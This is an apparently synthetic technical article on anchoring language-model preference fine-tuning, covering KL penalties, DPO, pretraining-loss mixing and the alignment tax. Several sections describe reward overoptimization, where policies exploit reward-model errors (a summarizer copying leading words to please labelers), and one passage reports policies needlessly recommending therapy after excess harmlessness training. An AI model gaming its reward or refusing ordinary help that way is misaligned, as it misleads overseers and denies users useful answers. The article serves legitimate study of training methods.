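# Anchoring fine-tuning to pretraining data or to a reference policy

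## Preference optimization, drift and the alignment tax

Preference optimization is the stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model toward responses that people prefer. By then, the model has learned most of what it can do by predicting text. Fine-tuning moves it away from that earlier state, and some of its abilities get worse. For example, a model that has become a better assistant may translate French less well than before. An anchor is any method that limits how far fine-tuning moves a model. Developers commonly use four: a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the model, continued training on pretraining text, stopping early, and averaging the new weights with the old ones. Most of the disagreement about anchors is over whether staying close to the earlier model on the training prompts also protects abilities that only the pretraining data exercises.

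### From next-token prediction to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush but then ran on about governors, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

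Researchers call a language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The later stages of training all change this policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the sequence of stages that most later recipes build on, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model trained on about 13,000 of these examples, still by next-token prediction.

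Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a set of 33,000, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which contractors preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, fitting minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 corresponds to even odds, and a difference of 2 to a prediction that people would choose $y_w$ about 88% of the time.

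In the last stage, the policy writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is on-policy training, because the responses come from the current model. PPO limits how much one update can gain by moving the policy far from the version that wrote the latest batch, but it does not limit the total drift over many updates. To discourage that drift, Ouyang and colleagues penalized divergence from a reference policy, in their case a frozen copy of the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

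Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, drops the reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ straight on pairs, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho(y)$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and β is a positive constant.

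The DPO loss falls when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even when both probabilities fall. Although the loss includes the reference policy, standard DPO computes it on a fixed dataset and doesn't use responses sampled from the current model.

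Many developers now add reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. A program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs correctly, and the result replaces the reward model's score. The open recipe Tülu 3, as Lambert describes it, uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice. Its reinforcement learning used 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. With so many stages, "the model before fine-tuning" can mean several different models, which matters a lot when measuring what a model lost in fine-tuning.

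### Measuring drift

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities under $P$ and $Q$, taken over samples from $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the samples come only from $P$. Reverse KL averages over samples from the model in training, while forward KL averages over samples from the data or the reference policy.

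Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Training then makes the policy less likely to produce B.

| Policy's probability of B | Reverse KL (policy ‖ reference) | Forward KL (reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

For the middle row, reverse KL is $0.99 \log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 \log(0.01/0.5) \approx 0.64$, and forward KL is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.61$, with natural logarithms. The two are nearly equal while the drift is small, but the gap widens as the policy's probability of B approaches zero. Forward KL then grows without limit, while reverse KL cannot rise above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ here, because a policy that never writes B contributes no samples of it. If instead the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.01 and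 the policy comes to give it 0.5, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL is therefore sensitive mainly to behaviors the policy gains, and forward KL to behaviors it loses.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows that each training stage minimizes KL divergence in its own direction. SFT minimizes a forward KL because its samples come from a dataset. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing a reverse KL to a version of the reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses.

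Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the policy, compute the log-ratio for each and take the mean. They also average over prompts, which ordinarily come from the training set. A small average means the policy has drifted little on prompts of that kind, but it could in principle have changed completely on a prompt unlike any of them.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants of seven sizes at Anthropic and found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy. They attribute this to the policy's changes still being small, since reward grows in proportion to a small change while KL grows with its square. Under this relation, doubling the gain in reward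 takes about four times the KL.

### Overoptimization and forgetting

An anchor may need to prevent two different harms. The first, reward overoptimization, occurs on the training prompts themselves. The reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons and makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it for long enough will produce responses that score well because of those mistakes. The learned reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

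Bai and colleagues observed this by splitting their comparison data in half, fitting a separate reward model to each half, optimizing a policy against one model and scoring it with the other. In one such run, the two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. Larger reward models were more robust. As Bai and colleagues note, the two halves could share the same flaws, so agreement between the scores does not prove that quality was still improving. They had seen the problem more plainly earlier in the project, when many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

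Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the model had before the current stage of training, and it can affect tasks that no training prompt covers. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API. More than 96% of the dataset was English, and about 57% of the prompts called for open-ended generation or brainstorming, while only about 18% called for classification or question answering. If the model became worse at French during training, the reward would barely change.

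Training on one kind of prompt can alter answers to another because the same weights serve both. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a first-order account of the mechanism. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on some general task and $\Delta\theta$ is a small change in the weights, the loss on that task changes by approximately $\langle g, \Delta\theta \rangle$, their inner product. The loss rises if this product is positive and stays roughly constant if the update is orthogonal to $g$. Ordinary preference training has no term to keep the product at zero for tasks outside its prompts. Sun and colleagues propose this as one of several sources of regression, along with data curation and refusal calibration.

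Overoptimization is also easier for developers to notice than forgetting, because it appears in responses that the training run already produces, while forgetting has to be tested for. Ouyang and colleagues treated the two separately. They used a KL penalty against overoptimization and mixed pretraining updates into PPO to counter the regressions they saw on public benchmarks.

### The alignment tax

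Researchers usually call the second harm the "alignment tax", a phrase that began with a wider meaning. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to an August 2019 talk in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", which need not be a lower test score. The Alignment Forum's *Aligning adds time* proposes that a responsible project would take at least 50% longer, or two years longer if that is less, than a project that cut every corner. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* still counts developer time and extra compute along with lost performance.

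In work on language models, the meaning of "alignment tax" has mostly narrowed to lost performance, and early measurements were reassuring. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested models with and without a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt hurt the smaller models and helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the final word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in formatting had a much larger effect.

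This is weak evidence about preference optimization, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, again with a small drop in performance on Lambada. But they minimized a forward KL from the prompted model on text from a large corpus such as the pretraining data, so training exercised the model's broad abilities while changing its manner. They cautioned that more intensive interventions might reduce performance.

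Bai and colleagues ran the test with RLHF. They compared each trained model with its raw counterpart on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC and TriviaQA. They reported severe "alignment taxes" for small models. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models beat their raw counterparts zero-shot (with the question alone) and roughly matched them few-shot (with worked examples before the question). Bai and colleagues called the gains "alignment bonuses" and suggested that they arise partly because larger models are less prone to forgetting.

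Bai and colleagues report two features of the set-up that favoured the large models. The human feedback concerned responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited models of that size best. The multiple-choice format also tended to raise large models' scores and lower small ones'. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results matters more for forgetting. Without examples, a base model may fail to give an answer it has learned in the expected form, and RLHF corrects this. The zero-shot gain could therefore come largely from better instruction-following, and the few-shot tie would then be the better guide to what the model has retained.

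Ouyang and colleagues saw regressions with models of up to 175 billion parameters, so model size is unlikely to fully explain the difference in results. Part of the explanation may be that the evaluations differed. Of the four datasets Ouyang and colleagues singled out (SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and a French-to-English translation set), Bai and colleagues tested only HellaSwag, and results on multiple-choice questions and trivia are weak evidence about translation. The pipelines also differed, since Bai and colleagues had no SFT stage on human demonstrations.

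The baseline can change the answer as much as the benchmark does. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a subtraction,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after safety training. Their experiments, however, start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through their makers' post-training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same two models as its base. Whatever those models lost on the way to becoming instruction-followers is missing from such figures.

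*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of the training mix with alignment-focused data and compared the resulting model with one from another reinforcement learning run that used the same compute. The aligned model scored higher on all four measures, including GPQA science questions (0.762 against 0.715) and SWE-Bench Pro software tasks (0.305 against 0.234). This is good evidence that the alignment data did not lower performance on those tests. Because both runs used reinforcement learning, the comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning itself lowered performance relative to the model before it.

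There is also no agreed size at which a performance loss becomes a problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which intervenes during pretraining, describes an average drop of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven benchmarks as a "minimal safety tax". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, advises ending reinforcement learning when the performance loss passes a threshold, typically a 2–5% regression on MMLU. The handbook also reserves "forgetting" for abilities that are gone and "tax" for abilities that a few examples in the prompt can restore. Most of the literature does not make this distinction, and here "tax" means any performance that a model loses on other tasks because of alignment, whether or not a better prompt would recover it. Testing the model with a few examples in the prompt is still useful because it distinguishes a change in how the model responds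 from a loss of knowledge.

### Four anchors and three questions

The four anchors intervene at different points:

- A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a charge proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, with a coefficient β.
- Pretraining-loss mixing adds next-token prediction on pretraining text to the fine-tuning objective, with a coefficient γ.
- Early stopping ends training, or picks an earlier checkpoint, before the reward has stopped rising.
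- Model merging averages the weights of the models before and after preference training.

These anchors, and any others, can be compared by asking which inputs the change is measured on, what the model is kept close to, and whether the limit applies to outputs or weights.

| Anchor | Inputs | Held to | Outputs or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Preference-training prompts | The reference policy | Outputs |
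| Pretraining-loss mixing | Pretraining text | The text itself | Outputs |
| Early stopping | None in the objective; the developer chooses what to monitor | The starting model, loosely | Weights, through the amount of training |
| Model merging | None | The model before preference training | Weights |

A limit on outputs acts directly only on the inputs where it is computed. A limit on weights affects behaviour on every input, including untested ones, but does not account for which weights matter for which ability. Sun and colleagues object on related grounds to both replay (training again on earlier data, as in pretraining-loss mixing) and KL penalties, because these methods shrink the update or penalize deviation without singling out the part of the update that does the damage. A KL penalty on English customer requests may still protect French translation, since the two share weights and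 a policy under the penalty moves less overall. The amount of protection has to be measured, since β alone does not determine it.

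## The KL penalty to a reference policy

With a KL penalty, training maximizes expected reward minus β times the reverse KL from the reference policy. Writing $\mathbb{E}_x$ for the average over training prompts, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on this objective, which they adapted from earlier work on music and dialogue. They gave three reasons for the penalty, none of which concerns abilities outside the training prompts. It keeps responses varied, and it keeps them in the range where the reward model is accurate. It also helped define their style tasks, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent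 and on topic.

### The optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses that rearranges into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

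$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalized.

Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response (reward 0) a probability of 0.9 and a good one (reward 1) a probability of 0.1. At β = 0.5, the good response's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, while the bad one's stays at 0.9. The good response's new probability is therefore 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45.

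| β | Factor on the good response | Its probability at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model.

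Training may stop well short of $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model and a known reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, their policies got clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, although longer training closed most of the gap.

### What the penalty preserves

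Dividing the optimum's probability for a response $a$ by its probability for a response $b$ gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference policy. For example, if the reward model scores British and American spelling equally, the policy keeps the reference's mix of the two. Errors persist in the same way if the reward model scores correct and incorrect dates equally, because the odds of getting the date right also stay the same.

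The optimum also stays within the reference's support, the set of responses to which the reference gives nonzero probability, because zero times $e^{r/\beta}$ is still zero. This guarantee has little practical effect for language models, because they give every string of tokens some probability, and when β is low, a higher reward can make up for a very small probability. At β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

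Both properties hold only on the training prompts. Suppose those prompts are all English customer requests, and two policies answer every one identically. One policy still translates French as well as the reference did, but the other produces nonsense when asked to translate it. The two policies have the same reward and the same KL, so the objective has the same value for both at every β.

Which of them training produces depends on the weights that the two tasks share. Suppose training adjusts a single number θ, adding θ to the log-odds of the good response in the example above and subtracting $k\theta$ from the log-odds of a correct French translation, which starts with a probability of 0.9. The optimum is θ = 1/β for every $k$, since the French prompts are not in the objective. At β = 0.5, the KL on training prompts is therefore 0.41 for every $k$, but the probability of a correct translation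 is 0.90 if $k = 0$, 0.55 if $k = 1$ and 0.14 if $k = 2$. Raising β to 2 brings the probability for $k = 2$ back up to 0.77, but the good response on the training prompt then only reaches 0.15. So a strong penalty can protect an ability that the training prompts don't cover, but in this toy model it does so by preventing most of the learning. In practice, Ouyang and colleagues could not remove their benchmark regressions by raising β alone.

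### Estimating the penalty token by token

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. If the policy gives the $t$-th token of a sampled response a probability of $p_t$ and the reference gives it $q_t$, the log-ratio for the whole response is therefore a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \left(\log p_t - \log q_t\right)$$

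Lambert gives code for this sum. A token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference adds 0.69 to the estimate, and one with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference subtracts 0.69. Ouyang and colleagues applied a penalty of β times the log-ratio at each token, while the reward model scored the whole response.

The KL estimate from a single response is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise with Rao–Blackwellization, a standard technique that replaces some of the sampling with exact averages.

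A more serious problem is where developers put the estimate. They can subtract it from the reward, or add it to the loss and let software differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the second approach, which a number of open-source projects and papers use, generally gives the wrong gradient. The software treats the sampled tokens as fixed, but changing the weights also changes which tokens the policy samples. Some implementations also ignore how an early token affects the divergence at later positions, so they compute a partial gradient at best.

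*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the gradient of the plain log-ratio is correct on average when developers subtract the log-ratio from the reward, but averages zero when they put it in the loss. In the loss, the penalty therefore adds noise without any anchoring. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out the same averages for two common alternatives. In the table, $\ell$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference for a sampled token, and $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$.

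| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1: $\ell$ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| K2: $\ell^2/2$ | Not the KL | Reverse KL |
| K3: $\ell + w - 1$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |

The K3 result follows from its gradient, $(1-w)\nabla\log\pi$. The term without $w$ averages to zero. Weighting the policy's samples by $w$ turns the other term into an average over the reference, $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\nabla \log \pi]$, which is the gradient of forward KL. Two teams can therefore report the same β and the same measured KL while one penalizes mainly behaviours the policy gains and the other mainly behaviours it loses. Here forward KL applies only to next tokens in text that the policy itself wrote in response to training prompts, so it may prevent less forgetting than its focus on lost behaviours suggests.

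### Setting β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β at each step:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

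If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the excess persists, β doubles in about 35 steps. If the KL falls below the target, β shrinks and the policy can move more freely away from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. For summarization they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

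With a KL target, the penalty acts somewhat like a budget for divergence from the reference policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a KL threshold. Lambert reports that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty altogether.

Ouyang and colleagues chose β by training policies at a range of values, with pretraining data mixed in, and having labelers rate the responses. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results. This is probably because the unpenalized policy exploited errors in the reward model, while at β = 2 a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by only 1.65, too little to teach the policy much. The ratings measured the quality of responses to prompts like those in training, so they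 don't show which β best retains other abilities.

The value 0.02 also does not transfer directly to other projects, because β sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 under the reference policy, whereas Ouyang and colleagues only shifted theirs so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average, so a point of reward may not mean the same thing in the two projects.

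### Which model to stay close to

Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained model as the reference policy for summarization. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned that model on books. Ouyang and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model whose training mix included 10% pretraining data.

When the reference is an SFT model, the penalty preserves the losses from supervised fine-tuning along with the gains. On French-to-English translation with examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 39.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Ouyang and colleagues' SFT model scored 35.1, and the model after PPO without pretraining data scored 26.6. Keeping the policy identical to that SFT model would have prevented roughly two thirds of the total loss, but not the rest. This estimate is approximate because the SFT model they tested was trained for longer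 than the one they used as the reference and, unlike it, without pretraining data. A pretrained reference avoids this problem, but it also pulls the policy back toward continuing text instead of answering, which is the behaviour that SFT was meant to change.

### DPO's implicit penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the same optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

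$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The loss for fitting a reward model depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term, which is the same for both, cancels. Substituting the log-ratios for the rewards gives the DPO loss. Its β is the KL penalty coefficient, although the loss has no separate KL term. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train the reference policy on the preferred responses.

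This derivation shows that DPO and penalized RL have the same optimum if the log-ratios are right for every possible response, but a fixed dataset contains only some responses. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses, to which the reference assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset therefore compares only the first two. A policy with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 has the same DPO loss as the reference, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two, but its reverse KL is infinite because the reference never produces the third.

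Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the rewards implied by DPO are nearly correct on the responses in the data. If the policy gives each of those responses slightly too little probability, the remainder must go to other responses. A real reference would give the third response a tiny probability instead of zero, so the KL would be finite but could still be very large.

Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty does have a bound. The optimal policy does at least as well on the objective as the reference, whose KL is zero, so β times its KL cannot exceed what it gains in reward. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, this gives

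$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

For $R = 1$ and β = 0.02, the bound on the KL divergence is 100 nats. This rules out an infinite divergence but is far too loose to show that the policy stays close to the reference policy.

To give DPO a similar guarantee, Song and colleagues added a reverse KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no preference labels. They tested this hybrid on summarizing Reddit posts. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the final KL was 27.1 nats, compared with 44.9 for plain DPO, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 46%, compared with 42%. With 2.8 billion parameters, the KL was 49.0 nats, compared with 69.0 for plain DPO, and the win rate was 51%, compared with 44%. This is good evidence that DPO's implicit penalty allows avoidable drift.

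It is less clear whether the extra drift hurts performance on other tasks. Song and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat and tested it on five benchmarks, including MMLU and grade-school mathematics. Its average score was 65.1 before training, 65.3 after DPO and 65.5 after the hybrid. However, they updated only the last four layers, which limited how much forgetting either method could cause.

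Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, raise a different objection to DPO: β stays the same throughout training. They set β separately for each preference pair and report better results on chatbot benchmarks. Their method changes how strongly the loss weighs each comparison but still relies on a fixed dataset.

### The Bayesian reading

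The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference describes RLHF better than reward maximization does. They point out that maximizing reward without the penalty leads to collapse, and that other methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses this interpretation and repeats the equivalence proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

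This view usefully separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target could be the reference policy with all responses that contain swearing removed and the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Developers could train a model toward that target, or they could sample from the reference policy and discard any response that contains a swear word, which causes no forgetting because the weights don't change.

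Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of KL during training, as Bai and colleagues observed.

The analogy can also make training seem more protective than it is. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule and receives no evidence about French keeps their prior about French. But if a neural network is trained to approximate the posterior on English customer requests, its behavior in French may still change, because it is fitted only on those requests.

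### The heavy-tail objection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a small KL limits the damage from reward errors even on the training prompts. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how often the reference policy's responses receive extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$.

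Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy could behave like the reference 99% of the time and otherwise give responses that score above 1,000. This would raise the average reward by about 15, with a KL of 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gave responses scoring above a million, once in every 100,000 times, the gain would be the same and the KL would be 0.0003 nats. Giving even higher-scoring responses even less often can keep the same gain while making the KL as small as desired. If the chance of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, each of the two policies would raise the average reward by about 10 with a KL of about 10 nats, so giving higher-scoring responses less often would not reduce the KL needed for the same gain.

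Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference's level as the KL goes to zero. The learned reward can therefore be very high with no real gain in utility. In the derivation above, heavy tails make $Z$ infinite at every β, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar result for selecting responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, so the problem isn't specific to KL.

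This concern depends first on whether real reward models have heavy tails, and the evidence suggests that current ones mostly don't. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. Scores for random tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed total score suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

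Developers can also bound the reward, which rules out the construction. If rewards have a maximum, the gain from extreme responses shrinks to zero as the policy gives them more rarely. Song and colleagues note that clipping and normalizing rewards is already standard in online training, and a pass-or-fail check on an answer is bounded by design. Kwa and colleagues accept this point but warn that clipping can introduce its own error where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

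Another reply is that the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training still has to find them. A response that the reference policy would write once in a billion times is unlikely to turn up among the 256,000 episodes used for InstructGPT. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on training dynamics. With a fixed β, they think reward and KL are more likely to both grow, possibly along with true utility. They are more pessimistic about holding the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Once the KL reaches the target, a policy can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added KL by letting its ordinary responses get worse.

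Light tails are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues' result that true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero also requires the error to be independent of the utility. They think that real reward models violate this assumption, and that this explains why other researchers have seen overoptimization with reward models that appear light-tailed.

Ziegler and colleagues' news summarizer shows an ordinary failure of this kind. The pretrained model began its summaries with the article's first three words 10% of the time, and the trained policy did so 78% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy, so the reward model learned to favour it. A shift of that size can add as little as 1.25 nats of KL divergence. At their β of 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.125, compared with a reward standard deviation of 1 under the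 reference policy.

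## Mixing the pretraining loss into preference optimization

A KL penalty computed on English customer requests does not directly preserve a model's ability in French. One remedy is to keep training the policy to predict text from the pretraining corpus while it learns from rewards. Ouyang and colleagues called PPO with this addition PPO-ptx and used it for their InstructGPT models.

### The objective and the algorithm

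PPO-ptx maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(d)\big]$$

The first expectation is the penalized reward from ordinary PPO, averaged over training prompts and the policy's own responses. In the second, $d$ is a document from the pretraining data, and $\log \pi_\theta(d)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities the policy assigns to the document's successive tokens. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second expectation. At γ = 0, the objective is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

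Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The ratio of about 1,400 between these coefficients doesn't measure how much pretraining text counts relative to the KL penalty, because they multiply quantities on different scales. β multiplies a log-ratio between two models, which is zero at the start of training, while γ multiplies the log-probability of a document, which is negative and usually large in magnitude. The effect of each term on training depends on the size of its gradients, which also depends on how the code averages over tokens. The value of γ is therefore no easier to transfer to another project than the value of β.

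Training runs as follows:

1. The policy starts as a copy of an SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference policy.
2. In each iteration, the policy writes 512 responses to training prompts. The reward model scores them, and the code subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. The code splits these 512 episodes (each a prompt with its response) at random into eight minibatches of 64.
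4. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient from the 64 episodes.
5. It then computes the gradient of the log-likelihood of randomly drawn pretraining documents and multiplies it by 27.8. There are eight documents for every episode, which works out at 512 per minibatch.
6. It adds the two gradients together and updates the weights once.

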